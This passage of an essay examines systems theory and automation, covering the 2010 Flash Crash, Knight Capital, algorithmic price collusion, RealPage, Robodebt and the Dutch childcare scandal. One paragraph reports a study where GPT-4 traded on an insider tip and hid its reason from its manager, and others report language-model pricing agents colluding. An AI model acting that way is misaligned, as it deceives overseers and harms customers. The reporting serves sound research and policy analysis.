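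An experienced auditor could have proposed the same conditions without reading Luhmann, so confirming them would lend his theory little support. His more distinctive claim is that people in each system correct errors on that system's own grounds. If so, a court might stop the council from using an accurate score because tenants had received no notice of it, and allow an inaccurate one because the council had followed the correct procedure. If judges mostly intervened according to how much harm an AI system did, regardless of the law, that would count against Luhmann.

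Leydesdorff wants to rescue the theory by measuring its concepts. He blames part of the trouble on Luhmann's later work, which defines observation as drawing a distinction and naming one side of it. In empirical research, this only creates a category. A sociologist who distinguishes judges who follow the score from those who follow the law still has to count each group.

Leydesdorff proposes treating the codes as hidden dimensions of communication. Researchers would count which words occur together in a large number of texts, then use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many separate patterns. The separation of the function systems then becomes a matter of degree and can change over time. Leydesdorff regards closure as a feature of the model only. In actual events the codes mix, as when a decision about how to organise a school affects both its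 income and its legal status.

In the city with the rent score, researchers could compare 10,000 written decisions from before the score with 10,000 from after it. Before the score, words like "notice" and "defence" would probably cluster in court judgments, and words like "deposit" and "yield" in landlords' files. If the clusters merged around the vocabulary of risk, this would be some evidence of de-differentiation. But clerks and letting agents who draft with the same language model may start to sound alike even if their decisions still differ as much as before. A judge who always follows the score can also still write in legal language, so the clusters could stay separate even if the score determined the rulings. It would be safer to look at how judges rule when the score and the law would lead to different rulings.

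*Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen* (Dickel, 2022) raises a doubt that better measurement would not remove, because Luhmann's readers disagree about what his theory implies for digital society. His followers often present the theory as ideal for such a society, since it already describes social life in terms of codes, programmes and information, but Nassehi sees continuity where Baecker sees a complete break. Niels Werber argues that, in Luhmann's terms, even cultures without writing turned their surroundings into information, so the theory cannot show what is new about computers. Scott Lash takes it to be a description of the recent information age that Luhmann mistook for a theory of all societies.

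Dickel thinks the theory describes an already digital society quite well but overlooks how things become digital. This happens at interfaces, such as forms, sensors and screens, which translate some of what people do into data and leave the rest out. Suppose the council's grant form asks only about income, rent and arrears. A tenant whose brother is about to move in and share the rent has nowhere to say so. If the form is the only way to apply, the tenant has lost a chance to influence the decision before any person or model applies a rule to the case.

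None of the four predictions from systems theory covers this loss. A judge reviewing the refusal might apply the law correctly to a file that does not mention the brother. Discretion helps little if the caseworker never hears the facts that would call for it, so what people were able to put on record matters as well as who made the decision.

Dickel also reports that Steffen Roth, who wants to rewrite social theory in digital terms, readily admits that his universal version has no definite content. Roth considers this a strength, and it may be one for a theory meant to cover everything, but it doesn't help predict what will happen to the tenant.

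### A model in which capacity can only fall

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses "structural coupling" to describe how losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture amplify one another. It does not cite Luhmann, who uses the term differently. His structural couplings include constitutions, which both serve and restrain a government. A reader who confused the two meanings would assume that links between systems make matters worse.

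Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. Sahoo expects it to get worse once very capable AI systems select information by how well it attracts attention. Ministries would spend their money on emergencies, and experts in prevention would leave because their work kept being interrupted. The remaining staff would be less able to challenge what AI systems recommend, so ministries would delegate more to them. Meanwhile, the systems would keep pursuing values that people had specified years earlier.

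This adds a useful step to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. They mainly explain why a government might stop wanting to serve people, whereas Sahoo explains how a government that still wanted to could lose the ability. The mathematical model gives this idea less support than it appears to. It describes human decision-making capacity, C, from one year to the next:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

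D is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI without deliberating themselves. U is 1 if human capacity goes unused that year, and 0 otherwise. A ministry that starts with a human capacity of 100, delegates half its decisions and keeps its experts busy has 96 left after one year and about 44 after twenty. If it delegates everything and leaves its experts idle, it has 83 left after one year and about 2 after twenty.

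Nothing in the equation can make capacity, C, rise. If the ministry hired and trained a hundred analysts, C would not increase. Even if it delegated nothing, C would only stay the same. The decline is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a result. When Sahoo varies the two rates, the point of no return comes after 8 to 50 years, but no positive rates could have produced a recovery. Sahoo nevertheless reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, which the equation as printed does not allow.

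Sahoo also tests the idea on the US federal budget. Spending on prevention reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. These figures are inconsistent, because $150 billion is 86 per cent of about $174 billion, and the federal government spent more than $2 trillion in 2007. Even correct figures would be little evidence about AI, which plays no part in the test. They could show that a government sometimes fails to rebuild what it cut in a crisis, but there might be many political reasons for that.

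The list of warning signs is more useful than the model. Sahoo suggests comparing how long people and AI systems take to reach a decision, recording how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs, and counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. A fall in challenges could mean that people have given up or that the recommendations have improved. A large number of challenges can mislead too. Sahoo warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution invites objections, rejects nearly all of them, and seems more trustworthy for having asked. The city could report that tenants lodged 2,000 objections to their rent scores in a year without mentioning that only eleven scores changed.

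## What has automation in finance shown?

Programs have traded on exchanges for decades, so finance has a long record against which to check these predictions. Because exchanges time-stamp every trade, investigators can often establish who could have stopped a failure, who did, and how long it took. Most of these programs were much simpler than today's AI, so we can learn more from them about speed and delegation than about agents that interpret vague instructions.

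### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, investigated this "Flash Crash" with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their joint report.

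Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It could have placed the orders by hand or set a minimum price instead.

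The rule was less cautious than it looks, because trading volume can rise without any new buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts it sold and then started selling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, and it finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which combined manual orders with several algorithms, had taken the company more than five hours.

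By 2:45:28, traders were offering to buy less than 1 per cent as many E-minis as they had been that morning. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. The pause starts automatically when a chain of waiting orders would otherwise push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant 6 index points. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes. Buyers came back and prices began to rise. The mutual fund's algorithm kept selling for about five more minutes, so the market recovered before anyone had corrected the program that helped cause the fall.

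Trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many trading firms had built pauses into their systems so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Pausing made sense for each firm, but when many withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few firms went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some of their usual shares. Shares then changed hands at placeholder prices at which nobody had expected to trade, some as low as a cent and others as high as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

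After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. Many of these came from small investors. Traders complained that the process was not transparent. The threshold also meant that an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price bore the loss, while one who had sold at 65 per cent below it got the shares back.

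The crash did not set off the existing market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a very large fall. Five weeks later the SEC approved circuit breakers for the individual shares of companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes.

### What the fast traders did and did not cause

Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the flash crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash* (2010), using confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classed 16 of the 15,422 accounts active that day as high-frequency traders, and these 16 made up about 29 per cent of the trading volume.

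The 2014 revision of "The Flash Crash", a study of the May 2010 crash in US markets, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Such traders tend to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves, so slower traders get a worse price. On a calm day this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds. When a large sale is already pushing prices down, it adds to the fall.

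In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues make the narrower claim that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The E-mini market also does not oblige anyone to keep buying, so it could fail without any program malfunctioning.

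The official explanation was widely criticised, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange disputed its emphasis on the mutual fund's order (Fortune, 2016). Attention later turned to Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who had practised spoofing, or trying to mislead others by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May 2010, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He received a year of home detention in January 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

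After the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered within the hour and regulators had a new rule in five weeks, but the criminal case took almost ten years. Researchers were also poorly placed to settle the argument over the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out, and that other researchers would probably never be able to check their findings.

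### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012 the problem lay inside a single firm, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme that morning, and Knight needed new code for its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

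A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server still held an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function relied on a counter to stop it when an order was complete, but programmers had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function started buying and selling, and it kept trading after the orders were complete.

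The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion too much of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion too much of others. It lost over $460 million getting rid of these positions.

People at Knight had several chances to prevent this. Trading opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the position exceeded it. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them.

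Knight could have disconnected the router at any time, but its staff had no instructions about when to do so. They tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well and made matters worse. The firm stopped the orders itself after 45 minutes. By the following July it had merged with another company.

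One of Knight's trading groups did have programs that shut down automatically when losses on certain strategies passed a limit. The previous October, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other programs might fail in a similar way.

Since 2011 the law had required brokers to have automatic limits that blocked mistaken orders and orders exceeding set amounts of capital. Knight's earlier reviews had concluded that it complied with this rule. Fourteen months after the incident, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in the agency's first case under the rule.

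### Why supervision moved to limits and halts

Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second that morning. A supervisor who needed two seconds to approve each trade would have been about 3,000 trades behind after approving the first.

The sociologist Charles Perrow described the general problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about disasters in nuclear plants, chemical factories and other risky technologies. In a loosely coupled organisation, such as a university, people can improvise. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can come back next week. In a tightly coupled process nobody has time to improvise, so designers have to build in slack beforehand.

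Perrow worried most about processes that are tightly coupled and also complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. Such processes need people on the spot who can investigate an odd symptom and try things out, but they also need a quick response that everyone has rehearsed. Knight's staff behaved like good investigators, but the firm lost about $10 million for each minute they spent investigating.

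Supervisors of fast markets have therefore largely given up judging individual trades. They set limits that block an order before it leaves the firm if it is too large or would commit too much money. Exchanges impose halts, such as the five-second pause. A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and cuts it off from the market. All three let people stop a process they cannot follow, if someone has chosen the right threshold in advance.

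People still exercise judgement under this arrangement, but they have to do it earlier and with less information. Whoever sets a limit must imagine a failure that has not happened yet. A limit that is too strict interrupts ordinary trading, while one that is too loose may never be reached. The 2010 flash crash, for example, did not trigger the market-wide circuit breakers.

Halts can also cause problems. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7 per cent. Prices hit both thresholds on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

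Circuit breakers have worked better in the United States. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. Prices still fell a long way because the bad news was real, but trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Kirilenko and colleagues also favoured short pauses over taxes on high-frequency trading, which they thought would mostly raise costs for ordinary investors.

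Those investors have gained a lot from automation. Until 2001 American exchanges quoted most shares in sixteenths of a dollar, so the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices, was usually at least 6.25 cents. For a heavily traded share it is now often one cent, which reduces the spread on 1,000 shares from $62.50 to $10. The switch to decimal prices explains part of the change, but *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that algorithms helped too. It used the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automated quotes in 2003 to study their effect, and found that spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, especially for large companies.

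Markets were also unsafe when people ran them. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. Computers generated some of the selling, but people still handled most of the trading, and many small investors could not reach their brokers by telephone. The index took almost two years to return to its previous peak.

### Programs that learn not to compete

In both failures, people could see within minutes that something was wrong. It is much harder to notice when pricing programs stop competing, because customers cannot know what the price would otherwise have been.

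Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied how this might happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market in which two sellers each left pricing to a simple learning program. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. After each round it updates the score:

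new score = old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round − old score)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight the program gives to the future. A low price may bring a high profit this round. But if the other seller then cuts its price too, the best score available next round is poor, and the score for the low price gradually falls.

The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not send each other messages. On a scale where sellers earn 100 under competition and 200 under a monopoly, they typically earned between 170 and 190. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, its rival also cut its price, and both then raised their prices again over the next few rounds. This resembles the punishment that keeps a human cartel together. The effect was weaker with three or four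 sellers, but it remained.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market where demand and the set of competitors stayed the same, so it was reasonable to doubt that the same thing would happen in a real market.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. The stations did not disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations without local competitors earned no more after adopting it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, by 28 per cent according to a 2020 working version of the study. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, as one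 would expect if the programs had to learn.

The study cannot show what the software was doing, and some stations identified as users may not have used it. Still, better demand forecasts or lower costs alone would not easily explain why margins rise only after both stations adopt the software.

Financial traders can compete less hard for profits, even though they do not set prices as a petrol station does. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates this with several learning programs that receive private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on the information, the price soon reflects it and the profit disappears. They earn more if they all trade moderately.

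The programs learned to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, an unusual price movement showed that someone had traded too aggressively, and the programs responded by trading aggressively for a time. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through artificial intelligence. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could not detect who had traded too aggressively. But aggressive trades sometimes lost a lot through bad luck, and the programs gave up on them too soon. Because they all learned with the same bias, none found out that aggressive trading would have been profitable, which is collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the programs made extra profit, and other investors could learn less from prices about what the asset was worth.

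### What competition law looks for

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. European law similarly forbids agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Two petrol station owners who meet and fix a price break the law, but they generally do not if each watches the other's prices and independently decides not to start a price war, even though motorists may pay just as much.

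This gap in the law exists because a court can order people not to make agreements, but it can hardly order a business to ignore its competitors' prices. The gap may not matter much when people set the prices, since rivals usually find it hard to coordinate without talking. Learning programs could make silent coordination easier. A prosecutor would then find no meetings or messages, and perhaps no employee who knew that the programs had stopped competing.

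In Luhmann's terms, the law's programme here refers to agreement, and without evidence of one, harm to customers is not enough.

Litigation over RealPage, a Texan software company, changed what the law covers in one respect. The company's software recommended rents to landlords, using other landlords' private data on what their tenants actually paid. The news organisation ProPublica drew attention to the software in October 2022, and tenants began to sue. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued too. They alleged that competing landlords were sharing sensitive data through the software, and that features such as automatic acceptance steered property managers towards its recommendations. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject the recommendations.

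Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data to calculate current rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. RealPage paid no fine to the department and admitted nothing. In 2025, New York and California also passed laws against certain shared pricing algorithms.

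All this happened about three years after ProPublica's report, and landlords had been using such software for much longer. Any tenants who overpaid cannot easily recover the money, because nobody knows what rent each would otherwise have paid.

Prosecutors could act because the landlords had all signed contracts with the same company and given it data. The programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues had no such link. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about hotel rooms in Las Vegas. It held that hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software, where the software did not pool their confidential information. After RealPage, landlords have reason to be careful about sharing data, but the owner of a program that learns from public prices faces much less legal risk.

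### When the trader is a language model

Language models may remove one reason for complacency about these simulations, which is that the programs took a long time to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked models such as GPT-4 to set prices for competing sellers and told them in ordinary English to earn long-run profit. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, and the models wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars. A manager could therefore accidentally encourage collusion with an instruction that a lawyer would not object to.

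Models also vary in how they treat rules. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio, was told that the firm was doing badly, and received an insider tip. It usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The test used one invented situation, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can't infer how often a current model would do the same. The result still shows why a record of an agent's own explanations may be a poor basis for supervising it.

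In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira placed language models in a simulated stock market and told some to look for undervalued shares and others to follow trends. They mostly kept to their instructions even when this lost money, whereas human traders would probably begin to deviate, each in their own way. So if thousands of investors used the same few models with similar prompts, they might all try to sell at once. The question of whether different language models make the same errors also arises in science and law.

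Officials have taken up several of these concerns. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 expected AI to make markets more efficient but possibly more volatile under stress, and advised exchanges to review their circuit breakers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, warned that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. It also said that models might collude without their owners intending or knowing it. In a survey the Bank published with the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024, 55 per cent of AI uses in British finance involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

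In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, published draft guidance that covered AI agents. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning about unauthorised actions by agents: "Overriding, redressing, or remediating these actions can be difficult or impossible for humans". The draft suggested adapting personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

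The board dropped that suggestion from its final guidance in October, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It instead advised firms to recognise that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. It also asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The furniture maker's monthly spending limit did not stop the plywood contract, but a trigger requiring the owner's consent to any commitment longer than three months would have.

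These triggers apply the lesson of Knight Capital to work that is slower and less uniform than trading. They have the same weakness, because someone has to think of the three-month rule before an agent signs a two-year agreement. The guidance is not binding, and a firm with loose triggers can work faster than one with strict ones.

The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, has been more worried about attacks. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey wrote to G20 ministers and central bankers in August, calling the cyber risk from the most advanced models the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He told firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or comes through shared technology. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they depend on the same component. A bank that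 planned to switch to a competitor's services during an outage would gain nothing if both relied on the same provider. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) adds that Bailey thinks G20 countries lack systems for managing the release of the most advanced models.

### The five predictions after forty years of computer trading

**Absorption** worked well where a failure was visible. The exchange's pause gave traders time to look for mistakes, others had the authority to cancel trades, and the SEC changed its rules within weeks. Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the router and 97 emails to warn them, but once the market opened they had too little time to use either. Pricing software is a harder case, since customers and prosecutors had years to act but little evidence.

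Luhmann's more specific claim, that each system corrects errors on its own grounds, also has some support. The SEC punished Knight for lacking controls rather than for losing $460 million, and competition law distinguished RealPage from the Las Vegas hotels by how they handled data, not by how much customers paid. The cancelled trades fit the claim less well. Officials chose the 60 per cent threshold after the event, apparently by looking for the worst cases. The rules on "clearly erroneous" trades arguably allowed this, but if the rules were that loose, the code explains little about the officials' choice.

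**Intensification** describes the speed correctly. Programs pursued the same profits as human traders, only much faster, and this sometimes hurt small investors. But it also predicts that outsiders will suffer more overall, and on most days they have paid less to trade. The evidence of lasting harm is stronger for petrol, in markets where both stations used pricing software, than for shares.

Automation in finance shows little sign of **de-differentiation**. Courts did not accept a profitable price as lawful just because an algorithm had recommended it, and regulators continued to apply rules about controls, agreements and fraud. But finance is a weak test, since most of the programs did economic work for economic ends. A better test would be a case in which a court let a credit score decide a legal question.

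**Centralisation** fits most of the record. Traders and letting agents now make fewer separate decisions, while the people who write limits, choose thresholds or design rent software affect thousands of transactions at a time. Yet those people did not always get the results they wanted, and in those cases no one fully gained the discretion that front-line staff had lost. The mutual fund set its algorithm to trade 9 per cent of the volume and helped to set off a crash, and Knight's managers could not stop their own router for 45 minutes.

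People have not lost their influence over markets. They have imposed halts, rewritten rules and taken a software company to court, and none of this is evidence of the decline that **Gradual Disempowerment** (Kulveit et al.) describes. But markets depend less on human traders than they did. On 6 May 2010, some firms turned their machines off and went back to trading by hand, but even then they had only enough people to cover a fraction of their shares. If a regulator ordered the machines off for a week today, the firms would first have to find people who still knew how to do the work.

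## What has automation in courts and public administration shown?

Officers in Australia's welfare department used to check suspected overpayments by hand. In 2015 the department began replacing their checks with a program that produced demands for money, and the government took more than four years to stop it. False debts are harder to notice than a crash in share prices, because only the people told to pay them can see that they are false.

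### How Robodebt made debts

Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), traces the scheme to the May 2015 budget of a government that had campaigned on reducing debt and won office in September 2013. Ministers expected a package in that budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering benefits from people who had understated their earnings.

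The Department of Human Services had long compared what people on benefits told it with what their employers told the tax office. Each year its officers checked the 20,000 or so cases with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies. They read the person's file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. Checking them at the old rate would have taken the officers 43 years, so the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

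Australian benefit law counts what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The program therefore divided the total evenly. Take a woman who earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She truthfully reports an income of zero each time. The program's calculation is:

(13 × A$1,300) ÷ 26 = A$650 a fortnight

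On paper she now has A$650 of undeclared income in every fortnight she spent on benefits. Klapdor's *Raising the allowance income free area* sets out the income test of the time. The first A$62 a fortnight did not affect an allowance, each dollar from there to A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. An income of A$650 would therefore have cut her benefit by A$94 plus A$240, or A$334. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of A$4,342, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty, even though she owes nothing.

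Income averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, reports an analysis of government data for the Royal Commission. Among people on benefits who had earnings, the share with a stable income over the year was lowest for those on youth payments, at under 3 per cent, and highest for those on parenting payments, at between 5 and 10 per cent. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then become a student, much like the woman in the example.

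People could in theory correct the figures before the program averaged them, but many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients got in touch. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although it told people on its own website to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. Some who did confirmed their annual total, which was correct, but were not warned that the program would then spread it over fortnights when they had earned nothing. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

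### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 still said that new legislation would be needed. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

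The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared this proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four people it had investigated. It had too little admissible evidence to refer the two officials for prosecution.

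In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January newspapers had reported many cases of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, and the suicide of a young man. Ministers defended the scheme, but Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at this point.

The Ombudsman, who can investigate the government but not give it orders, asked whether averaging was lawful. Officials produced a new opinion that allowed it "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers and officials relied on this report to answer their critics.

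Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could see the department's evidence, and several set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied in those cases and did not appeal, but it kept averaging for everybody else. An appeal might have produced a ruling that the department could not ignore. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear about them.

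A private law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but officials left the advice in draft. Two women then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, Madeleine Masterton's, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the proceedings, but the second case, Amato's, continued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts on that basis.

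The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. People received a further A$112 million through a class action in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. The broadcaster SBS puts the number of claimants at about 125,000, or an average of A$3,800 each. Those who asked for an individual assessment will not start receiving payments until mid-2028, thirteen years after the pilots.

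The scheme didn't even save much labour. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer people's questions.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Robodebt applied one crude rule to everybody, whereas the Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from examples. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reports that parents received a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimate of the costs, and that the authority checked their claims afterwards. By 2011 the authority had a computer system that could select suspicious claims. The risk model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and citizenship was one of its indicators.

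Models of this kind can learn a prejudice from uneven checks. Suppose Dutch and foreign parents make mistakes equally often, but officials have checked five times as large a share of the foreign parents' claims. Officials will then have found mistakes in about five times as large a share of all foreign parents' claims. If the model treats every unchecked claim as correct, it learns that foreign parents are a greater risk, and officials check them even more.

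A check could ruin a family because of how the authority read the law on repayments. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and prove it. If a parent had received €10,000 for the year and couldn't document €200 of her own share, she had to repay the full €10,000, even if she had acted in good faith. The authority could go back five years. Politicians and the public had demanded a hard line on fraud after it emerged in 2013 that a criminal gang had been claiming Dutch benefits for people who lived abroad. One anti-fraud team assumed that 80 per cent of the parents it investigated were "bad".

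Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The Council upheld the "all or nothing" reading until 23 October 2019, when it applied the principle of proportionality and reached the opposite result. Parliament had not changed the wording of the repayment clause. The court later apologised, as DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reports.

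In 2017 the authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned in a memo of serious problems in the system. Parliament did not see the full text until December 2020. By then, an official review had found that 94 per cent of the 25,000 to 35,000 people the authority had accused of malice or gross negligence were accused without justification. The government resigned in January 2021.

The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts. It found that budgets had counted on money from recovered benefits, which encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although some may have been removed even if there had been no debt.

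Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress, which has a budget approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Palmen hopes to finish by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handles about 300 claims a month and would need to handle at least 675 to meet that date. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) also cites newspaper sources who say that the state wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more, which delayed help for the real victims. The list of victims may still grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti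 asked the government about a November judgment that held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

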